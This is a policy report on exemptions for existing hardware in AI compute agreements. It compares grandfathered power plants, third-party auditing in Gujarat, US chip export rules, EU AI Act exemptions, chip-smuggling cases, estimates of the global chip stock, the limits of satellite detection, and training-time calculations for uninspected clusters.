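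In November 1999 the Justice Department filed seven lawsuits against electric utilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity*. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, count 46 plants whose owners the government sued. Some of the disputed work was already 15 to 20 years old. The utilities argued that replacing a worn part with a more reliable one was maintenance.

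Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, describe a case in which the rule discouraged an improvement. In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a design that used less fuel. An EPA official ruled that this was a modification, and the company had to promise not to run the plant more than before. In 2003 the EPA relaxed its position and decided to treat equipment replacement as routine if a year's replacements cost no more than 20 percent of the plant's capital cost. A federal court struck down the 2003 rule in 2006.

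### What the studies measured

The evidence is strongest on how long exempt plants last. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2022 paper, compares exempt boilers with boilers under New Source Review. It uses a new dataset of state pollution rules to separate the effects of the federal exemption from those of state law. An exempt boiler was 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in a given year, a reduction of 60 percent. That implies annual retirement rates of about 1.6 percent with the exemption and 4 percent without it. At those rates, 85 of 100 exempt boilers would still be running after ten years, compared with 66 of 100 others.

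Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours (48 days) a year. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate that the extra sulfur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year, compared with up to $65 billion in the 2022 version. The two versions' estimates of retirement and running hours are much closer, so those results deserve more confidence than the damage estimate. But they still depend on separating the effect of the exemption from the effect of age, which is difficult because the exempt boilers are the old ones.

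The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival* (Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues, 2020) covers coal-fired units in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012. Plants retired later where pollution limits were much stricter for new plants than for old ones. This is a correlation, and governments that protect old plants from pollution limits may also protect them in other ways.

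The effect on total pollution is much less certain. *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel, 2010) models how owners decide whether to keep, replace or clean up a boiler. Heutel fitted the model to data on about 1,800 US boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, of which 87 percent were exempt at the start. In his simulation, ending the exemption in 1985 cut sulfur dioxide by 60 percent within ten years. In a second version, in which owners could also comply by running their boilers less, the cut was only about 5 percent. Heutel prefers the first version because the real rule limited emissions per unit of fuel, so running a boiler less would not have helped an owner comply.

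Heutel also simulated making the rule for new plants 10 percent stricter while keeping the exemption. In the simulation, owners kept more old boilers, as the theory predicts, but total emissions still fell because the new boilers they did not build would mostly have burned coal. His estimates rely on exempt and non-exempt boilers of similar age, and he notes that owners may have bargained for their exemptions.

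Stavins cites work by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, who found that regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983 but had little effect on emissions. Stavins suggests that new plants may not have been much cleaner than old ones in that period. Heutel cites a study of printing and paint factories that found no significant difference in the age of equipment between states with and without exemptions.

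Bushnell and Wolfram examined whether owners avoided upgrades for fear of losing their exemption. Plants that already had scrubbers would lose little without the exemption, so they served as a comparison group. The 2006 draft covered nearly 900 coal units at more than 300 plants. In one version of the analysis, plants without scrubbers spent 6.1 percent less on capital during tougher enforcement from 1998 to 2002, but the other versions found no clear difference. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012), the published article, also reports lower investment, with no discernible effect on emissions. The utilities' warnings that enforcement would ruin the efficiency of old plants were probably exaggerated.

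Market forces can affect plant closures far more than exemptions do. Linn and McCormack (2019), in *The roles of energy markets and environmental regulation*, modelled the eastern US power system and found that electricity demand and natural gas prices explained nearly all the coal plant retirements between 2005 and 2015. An exemption can keep an old plant open longer, but not if the plant has no prospect of making a profit.

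### Auditors whom the plants chose

A less drastic alternative to exempting a site from audit is to let it choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested the effects of this arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

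The trial covered 473 plants. A randomly chosen 233 of them entered a new system for two years, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

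Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives and not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

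The plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. More honest reports might have changed little if nobody had acted on them. The trial introduced all the changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

This result applies to AI more directly than the power plant studies do, because when a data center owner hires a firm to certify a chip register, that firm is in the same position as Gujarat's auditors. A treaty body could assign inspectors at random, pay them from a common fund and send a second team to recount the chips at a sample of sites. Governments may resist losing their say over who inspects them. Even the IAEA, which employs its own inspectors, needs a state's consent to the individuals it sends.

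The false readings in Gujarat also suggest an easy check. If an unusual number of owners declared clusters just below a size limit, inspectors would have reason to look more closely at them. Some of those owners would be innocent, since building a smaller cluster to avoid inspection is legal.

### From boilers to chips

Stavins expects exemptions to do most harm when equipment lasts a long time and new equipment is much cleaner than old. Chips become outdated within years, so cars may be a better comparison than power plants. He cites a study of the stricter emission limits that the US set for new cars in 1981. The limits reduced new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years and kept older cars on the road, which raised carbon monoxide emissions by about 1 percent over the first four years. By the sixth year, emissions of all three pollutants in the study had fallen. If exempt chips followed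 this pattern, the harm would come early and then fade as owners scrapped them.

Companies replace working chips mainly because newer ones do more with the same electricity and space. A secret project might value an old chip because nobody is watching it. Buying 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, while running them takes about 120 megawatts, or roughly $84 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A government that had already bought the chips could afford to keep running them long after a company would have scrapped them.

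Owners could also add exempt capacity before the rule took effect. A power plant takes years to build, but a company with money and a supplier can add chips within months. An early cutoff date would limit this buildup, as would a short transition period like the 30 days the US export rule allows for shipments already in transit.

Unlike boilers, chips are also easy to move and resell. In Stavins's model, an exemption gives an old machine a value that its owner cannot transfer to a new one. An owner of exempt chips could sell the exemption with them, and the highest bidder might be whoever most wants to avoid inspection. Exempt chips from hundreds of harmless owners could then end up in a single cluster. An agreement could prevent this by ending the exemption whenever a chip changes hands or leaves its registered building.

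The studies also measure average effects, which matter for pollution because emissions from all plants add up. Under an AI agreement, one exempt cluster may be enough for a serious violation. Bushnell and Wolfram's finding of no effect on emissions is therefore not very reassuring, and Heutel's 60 percent does not estimate how much exemptions would weaken verification. The direction of the incentive does carry over: owners keep exempt equipment longer and use it more.

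Even that prediction is less certain for governments. US power companies respond to profits and to a regulator that can take them to court. Bialek and colleagues report Keohane's finding that plants cut their emissions when a lawsuit became likely. A government in an AI agreement faces no such court. It may accept costs that no company would, or leave an exemption unused because it values the agreement.

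### When an upgrade should end an exemption

An agreement that exempts existing clusters needs its own definition of modification, most obviously to cover chip replacement. Suppose a site has 10,000 exempt H100s, and new chips at the same price have 2.5 times the capacity. Under a rule like the EPA's 20 percent allowance, the owner could replace 2,000 chips a year without losing the exemption. The site would have 13,000 H100-equivalents after one year and 25,000 after five. An agreement could instead exempt a fixed list of serial numbers, so that the exempt stock could only shrink. Owners could still replace failed chips, but the replacements would be open to inspection.

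New network links are harder to catch with a rule based on cost. Ten separate clusters of 5,000 H100s together contain about $1.6 billion worth of chips, so a 20 percent allowance would permit over $300 million of work in a year. Connecting the clusters would probably cost much less, and it could create a single cluster of 50,000. New links between exempt clusters should therefore end the exemption whatever they cost, as they can under the MIRI draft, but inspectors would need a way to discover them.

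Better software can increase the amount of work a cluster does without any physical change. If it raises the chips' useful output from 30 to 45 percent of their peak, the site can do 50 percent more work. A data center could promise to limit its output, as Detroit Edison did, but checking that promise would require access to the computing records that the exemption keeps closed. A cap on electricity use would be easier to check from outside and could reveal added chips, but it would do little to limit gains from better code, which can get more work from the same power.

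Some upgrades should not end a data center's exemption. Utilities held back investment when they were unsure which changes would end theirs, and data center owners might likewise postpone security improvements or monitoring equipment. An agreement could list these upgrades in advance as permitted.

It could also include the end date that Congress left out. If negotiators justify an exemption by saying that old chips will be obsolete in five years, they can make it expire after five years. Owners still using the chips would then have to open them to inspection, even if they had never modified them.

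## AI chip rules in force and the exemptions they contain

A US export rule in force since November 19, 2026 gives existing data centers 90 days before they lose their exemption, whereas Congress set no end date for the exemption of old power plants. The rule is the latest in a series of American rules on AI chips, and the European Union has its own rules for AI products. These rules show what officials exempt and whose statements they accept, but they are a limited guide to a treaty because export and product rules bind companies, and none of them lets rival states inspect each other.

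### US rules before November 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and computing power of very large compute clusters, including ones they already had. The requirement applied from 10^20 operations per second in a single data center, or about 100,000 H100s. Hardly any cluster was that big in 2023, so almost every company was exempt. A company could also have avoided reporting by dividing 120,000 chips between two sites. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its detailed reporting rules.

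In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended an older licensing scheme to data centers. Once the bureau, which runs US export controls, had approved a foreign operator as a "validated end user", suppliers could ship chips to it without a licence for each order. In exchange, the operator had to accept on-site reviews by US officials. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024), the bureau could also demand details of the operator's customers and security, and the host government had to give assurances about the technology. The scheme removed the need for individual licences but made approved operators easier to inspect.

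The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes several exceptions. One was for buyers in 18 allies and partners. Another would have let a customer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, so a buyer could have collected 8,500 H100s in five years. Some large companies could have obtained a single approval to build data centers in most of the world, provided they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. Because that condition limited a share rather than a fixed number, a company that doubled its stock could also have doubled the number of chips it kept elsewhere. The government never enforced the rule, and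 announced in May 2025 that it would not.

By then Chinese companies had turned to renting chips that they could not buy. In October 2023 the bureau had restricted chip exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but had not said whether this covered rented computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

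The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, made it possible to sell some chips to China. It relied on exporters to certify that the sales would not reduce supply in the United States and that the recipient screened its own customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. Pillsbury, a law firm, explains that an independent US laboratory also had to choose and test a sample from each batch. This is a good way to confirm what kind of chip is leaving the country, but it cannot show how the chip is used after it arrives.

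A draft rule the press reported in March 2026 would have tied exemptions to monitoring and limits on clustering. Such conditions would make it harder for an owner to combine many exempt purchases into one large cluster. The rule the bureau released in November relies mainly on companies checking their customers.

### The trigger in the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data center will give such companies more than the 12,000,000 TPP mentioned earlier. Exceeding that threshold takes 758 H100s or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 newer chips each, by National Law Review's calculation.

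At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s could do about 9×10^24 FLOP in a year. This is nine times the MIRI draft's limit on new models, but about a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The threshold therefore leaves room for substantial AI work, but not for a frontier training run.

The rule's four exemptions rest on different claims and leave the bureau with different records:

| Provision | Exempts by | Who makes the claim | What the bureau can see |
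|---|---|---|---|
| Access of up to 12,000,000 TPP | Size | The data center, to its supplier | The supplier's records of customer checks |
| 90 days for existing services | Date | The data center | A licence application |
| Commercial recommender systems | Purpose | The supplier | A report on the customer, the capacity and the checks |
| US-headquartered recipients in five countries | Owner | The exporter | Monthly reports on shipments |

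The size exemption depends on how much capacity restricted companies can use, not on the data center's total capacity. A data center with 100,000 H100s needs no licence under this control if it rents 700 of them to restricted companies, but one with 800 needs a licence if it rents them all to such companies. Telling these cases apart requires the operator's customer records, because satellite images and chip counts don't show how many chips each customer rents.

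Lawyers also describe the total differently. WilmerHale describes it as the combined access of all covered companies, whereas Katten refers to the amount provided to one company and advises operators to track each customer group. Ten unrelated Chinese companies that each rented 700 H100s from one operator would all be exempt if counted separately, but their combined total of 7,000 would be nine times the threshold.

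The rule adds up a customer's chips across "linked data centers", so operators cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading the chips over several buildings. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that these are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The links can be digital or physical. This is much broader than the 2023 order, which applied to each data center separately.

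The test is harder to apply when the sites have different owners. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five operators, for 3,500 in total, and use its own software to divide a training job among them. The operators might not know about one another. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to restricted customers from the rest. That may be honest compliance, but an inspector would have to examine the network to check that the computing was actually separate.

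### Ninety days for existing operators

A data center that was already providing more than the threshold when the rule took effect has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists as an open question what happens to operators who apply but receive no licence in time.

The stated penalty is "future export restrictions", which would cut off new chips but leave existing ones in place. An operator that expects to need no more American chips for several years might accept the penalty and keep renting out the chips it has, much as power companies kept exempt boilers running. WilmerHale also points out that the text does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. The legal basis for enforcing the deadline is therefore much less clear than the deadline itself.

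The bureau also says some of these services were never lawful. It now reads its 2023 restriction as covering any export where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data center's computing. On that reading, chips bought for such a site had no date-based exemption, and the companies involved should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside export controls.

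An operator that wants to continue its service must apply to the bureau and describe its Chinese customers, but the same facts could be evidence of a violation since 2023. Some operators may therefore prefer to say nothing, which would leave the declaration incomplete. An AI agreement that requires owners to declare existing chips could avoid this by promising not to punish earlier use that they disclose by the deadline. The promise would have to exclude any use they left out, or owners would have no reason to be thorough.

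Under the half-of-computing test, Chinese companies could use almost 10,000 of the H100s at a 20,000-H100 site without being the main user, but under the new threshold they can use only 757 before the supplier needs a licence. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia told data center operators earlier in November that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator could satisfy that request and still be far over the new limit.

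### Exemptions for recommenders and American owners

The exclusion for recommender systems covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to sort or recommend what a business offers its users, such as goods or videos, according to the definition quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A system that also generates text, images or software does not qualify. A supplier using the exemption must send the bureau an online report identifying the customer and stating the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier made.

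The narrow definition leaves little room for argument about which software qualifies, but it doesn't show which software a cluster is running. A cluster that recommends videos during the day could train a language model at night, and the supplier who filed the report would have no direct way to notice. To check that a cluster runs qualifying software "exclusively", the bureau would need the operator's workload records or someone inside the data center.

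Katten also found a contradiction in the rule. The exception excludes recommender systems from the licence requirement, but the introductory text says that operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. It is therefore unclear whether the exemption is permanent or temporary. The bureau is taking comments until January 2027 and could settle the question then.

The exemption based on ownership is easier to verify. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need no licence if the recipient is headquartered in the US, and company records usually show where a recipient or its ultimate parent is based. Exporters' monthly reports are due by the first business day of the month after each shipment. According to Greenberg Traurig, the reports cover all the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the end users, and the type, quantity and TPP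 of the chips.

These reports would give the bureau a good record of where American companies' chips went, but not of how they were used there. The rule partly makes up for this by keeping the exemption narrow. WilmerHale notes that the separate control on renting has no exception for data centers that US companies run. An American company in Malaysia can therefore receive 10,000 H100s without a licence, but it needs one to rent 800 of them to a Chinese firm. In a treaty, a military data center could likewise be exempt from one duty, such as revealing its code, without being exempt from the rest.

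Shipments to the United Arab Emirates need no licence if the recipient and all end users are on a list of entities that the US government has approved, according to Legal 500. The US government decides who qualifies for the exemption, so the arrangement avoids self-designation.

According to National Law Review, the rule also does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data center inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. US officials can investigate such a site under domestic law, but the rule gives foreign governments no information about what the site is doing.

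### Who checks the claims

The rule makes suppliers do much of the checking. Before selling chips to a foreign data center, a supplier must find out how the data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, and keep that information ready for the bureau. The supplier must also consider parties beyond the immediate customer, because a permitted company may be training models for a restricted one.

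Suppliers depend on the customers they check, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants they audited. A supplier that asks difficult questions may lose a sale worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlike the auditors, though, it is legally responsible if it knew, or should have known, that the chips were going to a forbidden use. How much this improves the checks will depend on how often the bureau investigates.

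The rule's treatment of missing information would be worth copying. If a data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships anything. A refusal can therefore delay a shipment even when nobody can prove a violation. The IAEA had no comparable automatic penalty when North Korea closed two buildings to inspectors in 1993. An AI agreement could suspend chip deliveries to any state that refused an inspection, although this would have little effect on a state that makes its own chips.

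Owners must get a licence when the use of installed chips changes, even if they had no part in the original purchase. But the operator who would have to report such a change is also the person most likely to know about it.

The November rule also abolished the validated end-user scheme for data centers, Holland & Knight report. That scheme was the only arrangement in this series that offered faster access to chips in exchange for visits by US officials. The new system covers more data center activity and relies more on companies' written records.

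### Exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models and products, and contains no register of chips. Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, whether or not they change the model. High-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, are generally exempt if they are already on the market when the duties for such systems begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for use by public authorities must comply by a deadline in 2030.

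An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies therefore have longer to sell systems that will count as existing ones when the duties begin. A chip agreement would have the same problem if negotiators postponed its start date but kept the exemption for hardware installed before that date.

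Providers can also decide for themselves that a system in one of the listed uses is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. They must write down their reasons and show them to national authorities on request. The authorities can overrule a provider, and can fine it if it classified the system this way to avoid the rules. This kind of self-designation, with a possible later check, could work in an AI treaty where the evidence survives, as a product's design usually does. It would work less well for training runs, because the operator could delete the logs before anyone asked for them.

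The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. A system that also has a civilian use remains covered. A similar rule for data centers would exempt only the chips used exclusively for military work, and auditors could still inspect the civilian halls on the same campus. The EU can exempt military AI and still achieve the Act's purpose, which is to make products safe for people in its market. An agreement to restrain rival governments would lose much of its value with the same exemption.

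### How investigators exposed false claims

Smuggling cases provide some evidence of what happens when chips can be shipped on the basis of a seller's or buyer's statement. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone on to Malaysia. The authorities began investigating after an anonymous tip.

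In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two people who ran a California company with sending AI chips to China without a licence. One invoice named a customer in Singapore, but the paperwork alone could not show whether that was true. According to prosecutors, a US export control officer visited the address, found no such company there, and could not confirm that the chips had arrived in Singapore.

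A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty later that year to smuggling. Prosecutors said the defendants had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They also described false shipping documents and more than $50 million in payments from China. Payment records can be useful because a smuggler who invents a customer still has to be paid by the real one.

In a case made public in March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, and alleged that they had deceived auditors with thousands of dummy servers. Prosecutors described video of people using a hair dryer to move labels between real equipment and replicas. If the allegations are true, auditors visited and counted the servers but still got the wrong answer. The random check of 30 chips described earlier works only if inspectors can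 tell a working chip from an empty case with the right serial number, so they would have to switch on and test the machines in their sample.

Tom's Hardware also reports that restricted Nvidia B300 chips were found in a data center used by China Telecom, but does not say who found them. Cases like these cannot show how often companies lie about end users, because they include only people who attracted attention and probably leave out competent smugglers. They do show that investigators needed evidence from outside the declaration, such as a tip, a visit or a bank record.

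Host governments could supply more of that evidence. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. US officials could compare the imports with exporters' monthly reports. If exporters reported sending 20,000 chips to an operator that disclosed only 15,000, both governments would know to investigate the missing 5,000. They could also use the electricity figures to check roughly whether the chips were running.

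That comparison depends on two governments being willing to share records about companies. Neither the United States nor China has opened its own data centers to the other under any of these rules, so the American record is no evidence of how either would behave if inspected.

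## How much computing power could sit outside inspection

Comparing American exporters' reports with Malaysian import figures could reveal missing chips in Malaysia. The best public figures worldwide come from Epoch AI, which estimates the stock of AI chips from company accounts and analysts' reports, and locates data centers using permits and satellite images.

### The size of the stock

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how much capacity could be hidden. By their account, the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and has identified the facilities that house 15 percent.

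The 20.2 million figure is in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, and is Epoch AI's estimate of what companies had sold by the end of 2025. The ownership figures appear to use the same unit. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China, or 5.5 percent of the total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of computing power at just over 5 percent. Anyone counting chips in a building needs to know which unit a figure uses, because one of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

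The 15 percent is older than the other two figures. It probably comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large US data centers with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. According to its *AI data centers*, Epoch AI had located 26 percent of the world's capacity by March 2026 and 44 percent by September. The newest figure, in its *Methodology*, is 46 percent on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

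Researchers with no legal powers tripled the share they had located in about a year, which is one reason not to assume that the rest is hidden. Epoch AI also leaves out some sites on purpose. Its database focuses on large data centers that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States.

The 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner are not hidden either. The 1.12 million in China belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI puts in a single group. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A government could trace more by demanding the chip makers' sales records.

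They treat that last million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could be larger, because the limit assumes that nobody hides a chip whose owner is known. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's ownership data do not show which buildings hold them. A state could therefore hide a cluster that belongs to one of its best-known companies.

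Chips can also leave their recorded owner. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is enough to buy roughly 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI finds the pattern consistent with smuggling, although two countries' trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons.

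Estimates of China's computing power vary depending on what is included. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a total of 2.7 million, which includes smuggled chips and capacity rented from Western cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a separate study of customs records, which found that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 ended up in China.

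ChinaTalk then checked that total by estimating how much computing China's AI services need, and arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement depends on assuming that 20 percent of China's chips are running at any moment. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would put the second estimate between 1.9 and 5.6 million. A treaty body would need a much more accurate total to find undeclared capacity by subtracting what has been declared.

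The world total is uncertain too. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they still include chips that owners have retired. By Epoch AI's count, total capacity also grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would rise from 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 50 million by the end of 2026. The examples below start from 20 million because the ownership figures refer to the end-2025 stock.

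How much computing power escapes inspection depends first on which chips an agreement covers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. An agreement that inspected only these developers would therefore probably miss most of that capacity.

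| If inspectors covered only | Share of capacity left outside |
|---|---|
| The five developers with the most computing power | Probably more than half |
| The data centers that Epoch AI has located | About 54% (range 21 to 70%) |
| Chips owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Less than 30% |
| The audited sites in Plan A | 1.5% |

The third row is encouraging for a first register, because complete declarations from five companies would cover more of the stock than Epoch AI has located from outside. Reaching Plan A's coverage would then require finding thousands of smaller owners.

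### What a search can find

Epoch AI identifies data centers in satellite images by looking for cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment is the most useful for telling AI data centers from warehouses, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the cooling equipment changes as a site gets smaller.

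| H100-equivalents | Electricity | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could look like a hotel from above, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

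Electricity records likewise become less useful as clusters get smaller. A utility would notice a customer drawing 10 megawatts day and night, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and chip factories do that too. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. A cluster drawing 0.1 megawatts would be hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary business customers, and one at MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would draw about a fifth of that.

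The claim that satellites can find sites above 10 megawatts depends mainly on one small test. Joshua Clymer built a program that sorts satellite images into data centers and other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore does not establish where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the method begins to work. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

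False alarms would also limit a real search. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, a search of 100,000 buildings would produce 100 false leads. Checking 100 leads is manageable for an agency that can send someone to look, but not for one that needs the host government's permission for each visit.

A search for cooling equipment could miss some sites well above the supposed detection limit, even when the owner is not trying to hide them. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

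Sites are much harder to find when their owners hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined owner might hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) discusses underground buildings, sites inside power plants, and cooling that releases heat into a large body of water. An owner could also generate electricity on site, so that no utility has a record of it.

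Each of these measures can leave other evidence. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising because heat is hard to mask. Vibration sensors can reveal underground cooling machinery, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Construction workers and technicians may disclose a site, but smaller sites employ fewer people, so whistleblowers are less likely at the sites where satellites are also least useful.

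Even after a data center is found, the number of chips inside remains uncertain. Except for the largest sites, Epoch AI expects the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate 80 percent of the time. A data center closed to inspectors that appears to have 300,000 H100-equivalents could easily have 200,000 or 450,000. This uncertainty matters little where inspectors can count the chips, but it is a serious gap if a treaty lets a government bar inspectors from military sites and accepts the government's own figure.

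### How long a training run would take

The danger from a cluster that escapes inspection depends on what it could train, and how quickly. The calculation is:

**time = training FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)**

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. If utilization is 40 percent, 10,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers perform 10,000 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.4, or about 4×10^18, FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

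The table applies the same formula to four sizes. Sixteen H100-equivalents is the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster, and 750 is just below the threshold in the November 2026 US rule. Ten thousand is roughly the smallest site that satellites can be expected to find. The largest size, 300,000, is about that of Colossus 1, a data center xAI built in Memphis. That number is also 1.5 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents, the same share that Plan A would leave outside audited sites.

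One training run uses 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling for new models, and the other uses 5×10^26 FLOP, as much as Grok 4's. All times assume 40 percent utilization.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP, 16-bit | 10^24 FLOP, 8-bit | 5×10^26 FLOP, 16-bit | 5×10^26 FLOP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 2,500 years | 1,250 years |
| 750 | 39 days | 19 days | 53 years | 27 years |
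| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 1.5 days | 4 years | 2 years |
| 300,000 | 2.3 hours | 1.2 hours | 49 days | 24 days |

Epoch AI believes that most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers, so a negotiator would be safer planning with the shorter times. Halving utilization from 40 to 20 percent doubles all of these times. MIRI's estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP corresponds to 8-bit numbers and a utilization of about 50 percent.

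These times are for a single successful, uninterrupted run. A real project would also use computing power on experiments and failed attempts. The formula also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which can slow a large cluster or one made from old parts. But a secret project might not need to match Grok 4 to do something the agreement forbids.

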